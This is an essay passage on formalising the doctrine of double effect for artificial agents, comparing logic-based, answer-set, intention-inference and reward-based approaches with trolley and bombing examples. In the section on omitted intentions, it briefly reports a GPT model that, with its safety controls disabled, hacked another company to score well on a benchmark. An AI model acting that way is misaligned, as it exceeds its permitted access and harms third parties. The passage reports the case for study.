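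Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler describe another revision, for self-sacrifice, which permits harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm affects only itself. This would allow both the soldier's leap onto the grenade and Bob's amputation. The revision requires a logic that can express an agent's beliefs about itself as itself, because someone can have a belief about a person without realizing that they are that person.

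### Removing the people involved

To check F4, the program needs a definition of "means". Lindner and colleagues delete one effect and rerun the plan, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove everyone and everything involved in the harm:

1. List every person and object that the harmful fact mentions.
2. Delete every background statement that mentions any of them.
3. Check whether the program can now prove that the good effect does not occur. If it can, and the good effect was due after the harm, the harm is a means.

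The printed formulas for F1 and for this test seem to contain slips that reverse their meaning, but the prose around them is clear.

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first example, someone throws a stone at a window and the window breaks. Without the stone the window would not break, so the throw is a means to breaking it. In the second, someone hits a window with a bat. The program removes both the bat and the window, because the blow involves both. It again concludes that the window does not break, but now partly because there is no window. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the definition still works but is no longer intuitive. Strictly, the first example has the same flaw, since throwing a stone at a window also involves the window.

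This is a serious problem when the same person receives both the harm and the benefit. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that relieves her pain but shortens her life. The program tests whether the shortened life is a means to the relief by deleting every statement about the patient. This also removes the relief, so the harm counts as a means and F4 forbids the drug. Yet pain relief for the dying is one of the main cases people use the doctrine to defend.

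Removing people has an advantage over deleting effects. The deletion test permits the push from the footbridge if the program represents the man's fall and his death as separate facts. If the program instead removes the man, his body is no longer there to stop the trolley, so his death counts as a means. This is almost exactly Thomson's test of imagining that the one person had vanished. For the same reason, the removal test would forbid turning the trolley in the loop case.

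However, the test does not solve the problem of closeness in general. If the fat man in Foot's cave vanished, the explorers could walk out, so the test classifies his death as a side effect, which is the defence that Foot rejected.

The verdict can also depend on how the harm is worded. If a modeller records it only as "the trolley hits the man", the program removes the trolley as well. With no trolley, nobody on the track is in danger, so the harm does not count as a means and pushing the man off the footbridge passes F4.

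### Proving the trolley verdicts

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried their definitions on a switch case and a footbridge case, each with two people in danger instead of five. The two are at positions 4 and 5 on the main track. In the switch case, a third person is at position 3 on a side track. In the footbridge case, the agent can push a third person onto position 3 of the main track.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
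|---|---|---|
| Statements in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result for F4 | met | violated |

Checking F1 and F3 took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. Using the switch meets every condition, while pushing fails only F4, the causal test. Lindner and colleagues had given pushing a negative value, which was a second reason to forbid it in their model.

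The calculation for F2 is less clear. Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Turning the trolley starts one death and ends none, since the two people it saves were never dead. Read literally, F2 therefore gives a negative total and forbids the action. The total is positive only if the program counts deaths the action prevented, which is presumably why Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each case with and without the action.

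They took the two cases from *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which reports answers collected from about 5,000 visitors to a website between September 2003 and January 2004. The visitors came from 120 countries, though most were from English-speaking ones. Each saw three dilemmas and one control case, from a pool of 19 scenarios. The paper analyses four of the dilemmas and compares only people's first answers, so that earlier cases could not influence them.

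| Case | Harm to the one man | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise turns a train onto a side track | side effect | 89% |
| Frank shoves a man off a footbridge | means | 11% |
| Ned turns a train towards a man whose body will slow it down | means | 56% |
| Oscar turns a train towards a man standing in front of a heavy object that will slow it down | side effect | 72% |

The gap between Denise and Frank is large, but differences other than double effect could also explain it. Frank touches his victim and creates a new threat, while Denise only redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues designed the other two cases to remove these differences, and the gap shrank to 16 percentage points. The smaller gap is statistically significant, and it appeared in every group large enough to test, whether they divided people by sex, age, education, religion or exposure to moral philosophy.

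Few people could explain their answers. Of 330 people who permitted Denise's action but not Frank's and gave a usable explanation, only 30% named any factual difference between the cases, even though Hauser and colleagues accepted irrelevant differences. For Ned and Oscar, 3 of 23 people named one.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite this study as evidence that people's choices follow double effect. The study does suggest that people care whether a harm is a means, but most participants permitted Ned's action, which the doctrine forbids outright. A program that follows the doctrine would agree with the majority about Denise, Frank and Oscar, but not about Ned.

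### The doctrine of triple effect

Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is meant to handle cases like Ned's. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present it, an agent may bring about a harm that serves as a means, as long as the agent does not intend the harm. In their system, this means keeping F1 to F3 and dropping F4, so any action that passes their version of double effect also passes triple effect.

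Unfortunately, pushing the man off the footbridge also becomes permissible. F4 was the only condition it failed, so without F4 nothing forbids it. The program cannot prove that the agent intends the man's death, because the only intention it can derive is to save the two people on the track. No published rule lets it infer that an agent who chooses a means also intends it, so the program cannot draw Kamm's distinction between acting because of a harm and intending it.

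### Sketches for planners and decision processes

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted to check systems that don't use their logic. They require such a system to expose at least its intentions and prohibitions, so they can't verify one that exposes only its inputs and outputs.

A planner that uses STRIPS, a classic planning language, comes close to meeting this requirement. Its goals can serve as its intentions, and someone can supply a list of forbidden actions. It still needs a definition of "means". The proposed order-of-events test defines a means as something that an earlier action needed as a precondition.

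Lindner and colleagues object that this does not account for how different actions can contribute to different parts of a goal, as with Bob's tea and Alice's tea, or for combinations of actions, as with the electric light and the candle.

The test also misses some obvious means. Suppose a robot kills a guard and then walks through a door that it can use only if he is dead. His death is a precondition of the action that gets the robot inside, not of an earlier one, so it isn't a means under the literal definition. The test also misses the footbridge case, at least in Lindner and colleagues' model, because the plan's only action is the push, which doesn't have the man's death as a precondition.

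The second sketch concerns partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which model an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible without seeing the whole state of the world. POMDPs usually treat each state as a single unit, so good effects can't be separated from bad ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest splitting states into variables, assigning a moral value to each value a variable can take, and adding explicit goal states to represent intentions. They don't define "means" for these models, so F4 remains unsolved. Their logic also can't represent uncertainty, which POMDPs are mainly designed to handle. *Strength Factors* (2017) presents an uncertainty system for the same family of logics.

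### Answer-set programs without counterfactuals

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) also describes the world with an event calculus, but uses answer set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing the rules don't support. A condition such as "not possible" holds if there is no support for "possible".

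Berreby and colleagues were responding in part to an earlier trolley program by Pereira and Saptawijaya. One rule in that program labelled a killing as intentional if someone shoved a man onto the track, and another labelled it as unintentional if someone turned the trolley. The program then forbade intentional killing. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmers had already made the moral judgement, and would have to make it again for each new case. They wanted to describe the world without moral terms and then apply general moral rules to that description.

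Their model puts both trolley cases into one world. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of a side track, and another is on a bridge. The agent can turn the train or push the person on the bridge onto section 2. The train moves forward one section at a time, and if it reaches people it crashes, kills them and stops. Moving and crashing are like exogenous events, except that they happen whenever their preconditions hold rather than at set times.

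The program finds causes by following links that actually occurred. An event causes its effects, a fact causes any event that has it as a precondition, and these links combine into chains. Berreby and colleagues preferred this to a but-for test because that test can miss actual causes. For example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test even though she clearly broke the bottle. In their program, the chain runs from her throw to the broken bottle, and what Billy might have done is irrelevant. By the same method, the drone that bombed the refugee camp would be to blame.

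Saving people is harder to represent, because the program has to show why something did not happen. One event prevents a second if it ends a fact that could have led to the second event, all the second event's other preconditions hold, and the second event never occurs. If the agent pushes the man, the train hits him and stops, so this crash prevents the crash with the five. A moral rule forbids any action that leads to one undesirable event which prevents another, so the program forbids the push. If the agent turns the train, the turn itself prevents the crash with the five and the crash on the side track prevents nothing, so the program permits the turn.

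As with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the push fails only because it uses harm as a means. Berreby and colleagues count an event as undesirable if it ends someone's right, such as the right to stay alive, and a push by itself does not do that. They also equate using an event as a means with intending it. This avoids the gap that let the push pass triple effect, but it makes it impossible to express triple effect, which they leave for future work.

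Their definition of prevention is meant to guarantee that the prevented event would otherwise have happened, but it doesn't always. Suppose a fallen tree on section 3 would have stopped the train anyway. The program still finds a possible chain from the train on section 2 to a crash on section 4, because it checks what such events can lead to in general, not what would have happened in this case. It therefore derives that hitting the man saved the five, and it forbids the push. Forbidding a pointless killing is right, and the deletion test fails to do so, but the program reaches that verdict from a false causal claim.

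Bourgne, Ganascia and other colleagues later worked on a fuller account of actual causation, using the NESS test from law and philosophy. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. When two lamps light a room, each therefore counts as a cause of the light.

Pereira and Saptawijaya, by contrast, added counterfactuals. Their later work uses abductive logic programming, in which a program looks for assumptions that would explain its observations. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that this work uses counterfactuals to check whether a harm is a means, not to express the agent's regret about having to act. This makes it the closest of the logic-based approaches to the tests of Lindner and colleagues.

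Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praise this work but think that neither kind of logic program is expressive enough, since the doctrine involves beliefs and intentions as well as quantities. They may be right about more complicated cases, such as those where an agent has to reason about someone else's beliefs. But the two trolley cases don't show this, because all the machinery for knowledge, belief and duty produces a single intention, to save the two people, which a modeller could have written down directly.

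### Proving that there is no proof

The more expressive logic creates a problem, particularly for F1 and F3. F1 requires that the program cannot prove the action is forbidden, and F3 requires that it cannot prove the agent intends harm. In first-order logic, which can make general statements about all objects, a systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search may go on forever, and no general method can tell in advance which searches will end. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this limit for their own logic, which contains first-order logic. They hope to reduce the problem with a library of common proof patterns, and point out that people who verify software face the same difficulty and often overcome it.

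Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program checks whether a set of statements is consistent by searching for a contradiction. Because the search has to stop at some point in practice, the program treats the set as consistent if it finds no contradiction within a time limit. They tested it on 16 small problems with 2 to 15 premises. Proving a correct counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average, but rejecting an absurd one took 19.7 seconds on average and up to two minutes, mainly because of timeouts.

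If the program runs out of time while looking for a good intention, it forbids an action that may be fine, but if it runs out while looking for a prohibition or a harmful intention, it permits an action that may be wrong and that a faster computer might have forbidden. F4 has the same weakness, although its wording requires a proof, because to show that a harm is not a means, the program must establish that it cannot prove the good effect would be lost once the people involved are gone.

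Answer-set programs with a limited number of people, places and time steps avoid endless searches because the solver can check every possibility. But both answer-set solvers and theorem provers can treat a forbidden action as permitted if nobody has written down the prohibition.

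## What an artificial agent intends

Double effect forbids an agent from intending harm, whether as an end or as a means. HERA tests this with a set of intentions that the modeller writes, and the test for plans uses the plan's goals. Neither test checks whether those intentions or goals are accurate.

### Leaving an aim off the list

Suppose a military drone drops a bomb on a munitions depot. The bomb destroys the depot and kills civilians nearby, and the enemy surrenders because of the deaths. The drone's designers want the surrender and chose the target for that reason. The modeller assigns a value of 2 to depot=destroyed, −5 to civilians=dead, 10 to war=over and 0 to the bombing itself.

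| Condition | Goals: depot destroyed and war over | Goal: depot destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bad action | met | met |
| 2. A good goal | met | met |
| 3. No bad goal | met | met |
| 4. No harm as a means | violated | met |
| 5. Total above zero | met (7) | met (7) |

The plan, the causal model and the outcome are the same in both columns. Deleting one goal makes a forbidden plan permissible, because condition 4 covers only harms that help bring about a listed goal.

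HERA's version would still forbid the bombing, since it rules out harm that leads to anything good. But it would not catch designers who want the civilians dead out of revenge and leave revenge off the list. Nothing good needs to come from those deaths, so only the condition against bad intentions could forbid the bombing, and the omission allows the plan to satisfy that condition.

This is an old complaint about double effect. In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, Roughley recalls Pascal's objection to the Jesuits that an agent could make almost any action permissible just by redirecting the intention. Redirecting is easier for the designer of an artificial agent, who only has to delete a line, than for a person, who has to change what they intend.

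An intention can also be left off the list innocently. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a GPT model whose operator had disabled its safety controls and asked it only to score well on a security benchmark. The model chose to hack another company as the fastest way to do this, and nobody had listed the hacking as an aim because the choice was the model's. The paper cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means you take to your end. On her view, the list of intentions must include whatever means the system picks.

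### Intention as an operator

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic, "intends" is a basic operator, and the program derives intentions from duties that the modellers wrote down. An older tradition in artificial intelligence gives intention more structure. Cohen and Levesque defined it in 1990 as "choice with commitment". As *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarizes their account, an intention gives the agent a problem to solve and limits which other intentions it can adopt. The agent also tracks whether its attempts succeed, and it need not intend every side effect it expects.

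Double effect needs the last point, but Cohen and Levesque build intentions out of the agent's goals and beliefs, so someone still has to supply those. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add that this logic can't express how much an agent values an outcome, or what would have happened otherwise. Logics of this kind are also hard to apply to a trained neural network, which doesn't come with a list of goals and beliefs.

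### Inferring intentions from a choice

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, and they infer its intentions from what it would have done if its action had made no difference to an outcome. Utility here measures how much the agent itself wants each outcome, so it can differ from the moral value u.

An agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing action a if some set O′, which contains O, meets two conditions:

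1. If the variables in O′ were certain to take the values that a would give them, some alternative action would have at least as much expected utility as a.
2. No smaller set within O′ has this property.

The basic idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) is that an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. The modeller chooses the "reference set" of alternative actions.

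One of their examples is Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. To put numbers on it, suppose Bob values the payment at 10, the loss of his garage at −4 and the loss of Alice's car at −2. The equations are:

- Burned := Fire
- Paid := Burned
- CarDestroyed := Burned

Setting the fire gives Bob 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, and doing nothing gives him 0. The test guarantees one outcome at a time and recalculates the value of doing nothing.

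| Guaranteed outcome | What happens if Bob does nothing | Bob's utility | Does he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment | he gets the money, and the garage and car survive | 10 | yes |
| garage burned | the payment and the loss of the car follow | 4 | yes |
| car destroyed | only the car is lost | −2 | no |

Bob would have no reason to light the fire if the payment were guaranteed, so he intends the payment. He would also have no reason to light it if the garage were certain to burn anyway, so he intends the burning too, although he dislikes it. The payment is his aim, and the burning is a means to it. If the loss of the car were guaranteed, he would still have a reason to light the fire, so the loss is a side effect. Guaranteeing the car's loss together with the payment or the burning would remove his reason, but the loss would still be a side effect because guaranteeing the payment or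 the burning alone is enough.

The definition allows sets of several outcomes because an agent can have several reasons for acting. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If he gains 50 from each death and expects no punishment, the bomb is worth 100 to him. If one death were guaranteed whatever he did, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so he would still plant the bomb. A test of single outcomes would therefore find that he intended neither death. If both deaths were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100, as much as planting the bomb. No smaller set of outcomes has this effect, so he intends both deaths.

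The law often uses a broader notion of intent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) includes "oblique" intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Under this definition, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money intends to kill the passengers, even if he would rather they survived. Ward and colleagues exclude oblique intent. Double effect must exclude it too, because otherwise the bystander at the trolley switch would intend the one man's death.

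Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that in everyday speech people more readily call a harm intentional when they disapprove of it. They might say that someone who turned a trolley onto a workman intended his death if the aim was to save a rare wildflower, but not if it was to save five people. The choice-based test counts the death as a side effect in both cases, because guaranteeing it wouldn't save the flower or the five people. Only the requirement that the good outweigh the bad can then forbid turning the trolley to save the flower.

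The test doesn't solve the problem of closeness, though. In Thomson's loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man but doesn't intend to kill him. If one variable represents both, the bystander intends the man's death.

### Outcomes, settings and comparisons

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that the intended outcome is the one the agent likes best among those it thinks its action could produce.

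Ward and colleagues show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention can fail. In their example, a recommender system gets utility when a user keeps watching, so it shows addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system even more utility but has nothing to do with what it showed. Under the definition, the system intends the user to keep watching only in the case where the user falls asleep, because that outcome has the highest utility. It doesn't intend the watching that its videos cause.

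To fix this, Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome only in certain "settings", which are ways that chance factors could turn out. They look for the smallest collection of outcomes and settings that would make an alternative policy just as good. This excludes settings in which the user is asleep, because the choice of video makes no difference there. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

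The test can still miss one of an agent's aims, depending on which alternatives are in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at 1 and pays an overhead of 1 for any programme. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a net value of 8, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a net value of 6. Daniel picks programme 1. If 5 schools were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth 9 and he would switch, so by the test, he intends only the schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he would choose it only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so he intends both, which seems right.

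They treat this freedom to choose the alternatives as useful, but it brings back the problem of the edited list. Suppose a robot poisons a man because poison is quieter than a gun. If the modeller compares poisoning only with shooting, the man dies either way, so by this test the robot intends only to be quiet. Comparing poisoning with doing nothing would show that the robot intends to kill him.

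The definition can also miss an aim when the agent values the means to it for its own sake. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student values good grades and the job they lead to at 10 each, and studying has a disutility of 1, so studying is worth 19 to her. Guaranteeing the job alone would make not studying worth 10, while guaranteeing the grades would make it worth 20, because the job follows. Since the grades are enough by themselves, the job never belongs to a smallest set, and the student doesn't count as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the model by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values about the grades from their effect on the job. Ward and colleagues also require a smallest set, so their definition has the same problem.

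### Tests on a game player and GPT-4

All these calculations must use the agent's real utilities. A modeller who used the moral values instead could never detect an agent that wants harm for its own sake. If a harm has a negative value and no good effects, guaranteeing it only makes the alternative look worse, so the calculations would always classify the harm as unintended.

Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based on behaviour. As in the first, outcomes are guaranteed, but here an agent counts as intending them if it would change its policy in response. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that adapts optimally to every change and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain.

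Ward and colleagues first applied their behavioural definition of intention to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it, so by the definition it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every combination of outcomes because they considered that infeasible.

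They also tested GPT-4, a leading language model at the time but since overtaken by much stronger ones. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that fixed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed.

| Situation | Outcome fixed | Change in the answer | Did GPT-4 intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a suspected heart attack asks about aspirin | an ambulance is coming | advises aspirin instead of only urging the user to get help | yes |
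| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | the user mentions a banana | stops hinting | yes |
| The same task | the user mentions an apple | none, it keeps hinting at bananas | no |
| The user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | the user says "monkey" | moves on to "banana" | yes, as a means |
| A user wants French instructions for an explosive translated | the user already knows how to make it | refuses to translate | apparently yes |

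These are demonstrations, with a single exchange for each case. The last one also shows how the method can mislead. Taken literally, the result means that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive, because it stopped helping once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Or it may have already recognized them, and the name led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than hold an outcome fixed.

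*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such cases are hard to settle. Someone watching a dog can assume that it wants unattended food and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. A coding agent provides more evidence than a model that only converses, because its actions can be compared with its words.

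*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions bring reward without building a model of the world. It starts from a legal definition under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. The reward could stand in for wanting, though the paper says that "belief" may be a stretch for an agent with no model. If such agents can have intentions, a test that identifies intentions from a planner's goals would miss them.

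*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. This avoids guessing at a network's beliefs, but it captures the designers' aims more than anything the system learned in training. There is still no standard definition, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that develops its own account, describes reaching a consensus on one as an open problem.

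### Scanlon's objection

Even a perfect test of intention might be irrelevant to permissibility. T. M. Scanlon argues this in his part of *Intention and Permissibility*, a symposium with Jonathan Dancy, where he develops a criticism by Thomson. He imagines a commander who asks the prime minister to approve a raid that will destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians, which would probably weaken public support for the war. Scanlon thinks it would be absurd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander intends the deaths.

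Scanlon's explanation is that people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge how someone else decided. If I break a promise for money, you can fairly criticize my reasoning, because I thought the money justified it. But the act was wrong because I had promised.

He applies this to a hospital patient who needs a drug. Doctors may give the drug to five other patients with the same disease if there isn't enough for everyone. Everyone Scanlon asked agreed that they may not withhold it so that the patient dies and his organs save five people. According to double effect, the doctors intend his death only in the second case. Scanlon says instead that the duty to treat him has an exception for other patients who need the drug, but none for people who would benefit from his death. He leaves open whether intentions matter directly in some other cases. He admits that the loop case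 is a problem for a general ban on justifying a death by its benefits, since he thinks the bystander may turn that trolley.

McMahan (2009) defends the older view in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, though he concedes that double effect is probably now a minority position among moral philosophers. He replies that people don't have to inspect their intentions before acting. A terror bomber who asks whether he may drop his bombs already has a reason in mind, and we can tell him that he may not act for that reason.

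McMahan also argues that the objection proves too much. If a murderer is about to kill an innocent man, and you could stop her only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, you may refuse. But if you then shoot the man yourself, breaking the same bones, to keep his organs in good condition for transplants, the killing seems wrong, even though he is no worse off because he was about to die anyway. Philosophers who agree, and who explain it by the difference between killing and letting die, already accept that permissibility can depend on a fact about the agent, so it is harder for them to dismiss intention for being such a fact. Scanlon could answer that killing is something the agent does, whereas an intention is a reason for doing it, so the parallel is suggestive but not decisive.

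Scanlon also argues that permissibility concerns options an agent can choose, and that nobody can choose which considerations to see as reasons. McMahan describes someone who could easily save a stranger but is indifferent to her and would gain nothing by saving her. Her need is the only reason to save her, and he doesn't see it as one. Scanlon's argument seems to imply that he can't choose to save her, so letting her die would not be wrong. McMahan takes this implication to refute the argument.

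Walen (2004), in *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*, gives the reply that matters most for machines. Two doctors give the same lethal dose of morphine, one to relieve pain and the other to kill. Their actions look identical, but their plans differ. If the patient survives, the first doctor may have succeeded, while the second has failed and has to think about what to do next. Walen argues that people can choose between such plans even if they can't choose their reasons.

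### Keeping only the causal condition

If Scanlon is right, a program could ignore intentions and rely on causes alone. HERA's fourth condition already does this, so it forbids throwing the trolley switch if surgeons later use the dead man's organs to save a stranger. In Roughley's wartime version, a pilot bombs a depot and the enemy surrenders only because children nearby died, though the pilot never planned for their deaths to have this effect. A purely causal condition forbids this raid but would permit it if the deaths had achieved nothing.

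Scanlon's own treatment of bombing suggests a milder rule. He holds that a raid that destroys a plant and also demoralizes the public is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. A program could imitate this by not counting any benefit that depends on a harm.

| Case | Total with all benefits | Total without benefits that depend on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley switch | 4 | 4 |
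| Footbridge | 4 | −1 |
| Drone, depot worth 2 | 7 | −3 |
| Drone, depot worth 8 | 13 | 3 |

This rule separates the two trolley cases without mentioning intentions, and editing the drone's list of goals no longer changes the verdict. It also permits Roughley's raid if the depot is valuable enough. But it would forbid turning the trolley in the loop case, at least if the man's death stops the trolley. It would also forbid amputating a leg to save the patient's life unless it made an exception for people who benefit from their own injury. It also inherits the problem of closeness.

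A program that uses the agent's own model would still rule out some badly intended acts. In Thomson's example, Alfred gives his dying wife what he thinks is poison but is really the only cure. Even the do-no-harm principle forbids this act, which is harmless in reality, because it kills her in Alfred's model. *Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect* argues that permissibility should rest on the agent's actual beliefs.

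The milder rule can't detect an agent that causes a justified harm for a bad reason. If the depot is worth 8, the rule permits the bombing even when the drone's aim is to kill the civilians. Scanlon would accept that verdict and criticize whoever chose the aim. But the aim affects what the drone does next. If the raid destroys the depot and the civilians survive, the drone has a reason to return only if it aimed to kill them. Checking one fixed plan would miss this difference, so a system that replans after failure also needs a test of its aims, even if those aims don't affect whether the first raid was permissible.

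## What causal tests capture that rewards do not

Many AI systems try to choose actions that maximize a reward, which is a number that designers attach to states or actions. A well-chosen reward can reproduce the verdicts of double effect, without rerunning plans with effects deleted, for a single task that the designer fully understands, but not across tasks in which the same things happen for different reasons.

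### Two tasks with the same history

Two small tasks, adapted from an abstract example by Lindner and colleagues, show why. A robot in a house full of smoke can set off an alarm, which flashes a light (p) and hurts the resident's ears (the harm, h). An exogenous event can then make her leave the house (the goal, g). All three facts are false at first. The harm has a value of −1, the goal 5, and everything else, including setting off the alarm, 0.

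- **Task A**: the event makes g true if p is true. The resident leaves because she sees the light.
- **Task B**: the event makes g true if h is true. The resident leaves because her ears hurt.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing true (value 0) | nothing true (value 0) |
| After the alarm | p and h true (value −1) | p and h true (value −1) |
| After the event | p, h and g true (value 4) | p, h and g true (value 4) |
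| Rerun with h deleted from the alarm's effects | she leaves | she stays |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden |

The plan meets four of the five conditions of double effect in both tasks. Only the ban on harm as a means separates them.

A history is the full record of a run, with every state and action. Any reward that depends only on the history must be the same in both tasks, because the history is the same. This holds whether the reward adds up values for single states or scores the whole sequence at once. It also holds for rewards learned from people's ratings.

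Comparing the plan with its alternatives doesn't distinguish the two tasks. The robot's only other option is to do nothing, which leaves all three facts false in both tasks, so a robot that maximizes reward will make the same choice in each.

Trial and error doesn't help either. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes work by Abel and colleagues in which an agent has to learn ethics as a hidden utility function. But the robot could set off the alarm any number of times without learning which task it is in, because the deletion test requires a run in which the light flashes and no one is hurt, and none of the robot's actions can produce one.

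This is also why some of the other principles for plans, including two that use counterfactuals, treat the tasks alike.

| Principle | Alarm in task A | Alarm in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | forbidden |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden |

Do-no-harm and the Asimovian principle depend on what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, which is the same in both tasks. The last two principles depend instead on what would have happened if the same action had lacked one of its effects.

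The example proves that a reward does not capture a distinction, but the distinction may not matter much. Someone who cares only about outcomes would want the same verdict in both tasks, and many people would probably set off the alarm in task B without hesitation. The two matched train cases in the study by Hauser and colleagues suggest that the difference affects ordinary judgement, but only modestly.

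### What a designer can do with one task

Suppose the designer knows that the robot will face only task B. Giving the alarm a value of −10 lowers the plan's total from 4 to −6, so the robot does better by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues similarly gave pushing the man off the footbridge a value of −1.

For any single task, a designer can encode the results of the double-effect test in a reward based on histories, at least up to some maximum plan length. The history includes the robot's actions, so it identifies the plan. The designer can run the test on every possible plan and attach a large penalty to the history of each one that fails. A robot that maximizes this reward will avoid every forbidden plan whenever a permitted alternative exists.

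Even within one task, a reward has to cover actions as well as states to separate plans that use harm as a means from plans that don't. Suppose a robot injures a guard and then enters the room he was protecting. It can slip past him, which works only because he is injured, or use a side door, which would have worked anyway. Only the first plan uses the injury as a means, but both pass through the same states, so a reward for states alone can't separate them.

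The designer has to know the verdicts before writing the penalties, and the penalties can go out of date. If the resident in task A loses her sight, she may still leave when the alarm goes off, but now because it hurts her ears, so task A has become task B. The reward has no penalty for the alarm, so the robot keeps using it.

A more flexible solution is to add a simulated run to the state, using copies of p, h and g called p′, h′ and g′, which also start out false. The alarm makes p′ true but leaves h′ false, and the event applies the same rule to the copies as to the originals. g′ then ends up true in task A and false in task B. One reward can cover both tasks if it uses the usual values and subtracts 10 when g is true and g′ is false. The alarm then scores 4 in task A and −6 in task B, while doing nothing scores 0 in both.

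If several actions cause the harm, the state must include a separate copy for each combination of deletions. Whoever writes the rule for g′ also has to know whether the resident responds to the light or to the pain.

A fuller description of the world can have the same effect. If the state records whether the resident can see, the designer can penalize the alarm only when she can't. But the designer would think of this only after working out why the resident's eyesight matters.

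The inexpressibility claim therefore applies only to a single reward that has to cover several tasks and receives only the ordinary record of states and actions. It doesn't show that double effect conflicts with maximizing a number. The rule suggested earlier for judging plans without intentions also produces a number. It leaves out any benefit that depends on a harm, and gives the alarm 4 in task A and −1 in task B, but a program needs a causal model to calculate these values.

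### Planners that rank plans

Several ethical planners use something other than a simple sum of values, and most of them still judge a plan by its history. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built an agent that picks the least unethical plan available. Designers rank a set of ethical concerns, so that killing is worse than stealing, for example, and stealing is worse than lying. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides from 2021, gives the rule for comparing two plans:

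1. A plan that violates a concern is worse than one that violates none.
2. If both violate concerns, leave out the ones they share. The plan with the more serious remaining violation is worse.
3. If their worst violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft chooses to turn left, which will damage the aircraft and some airport equipment. Turning right would also damage the aircraft and might hit people, and carrying on might cause a collision with a manned aircraft. Double effect can forbid every option, whereas a ranking always leaves at least one available.

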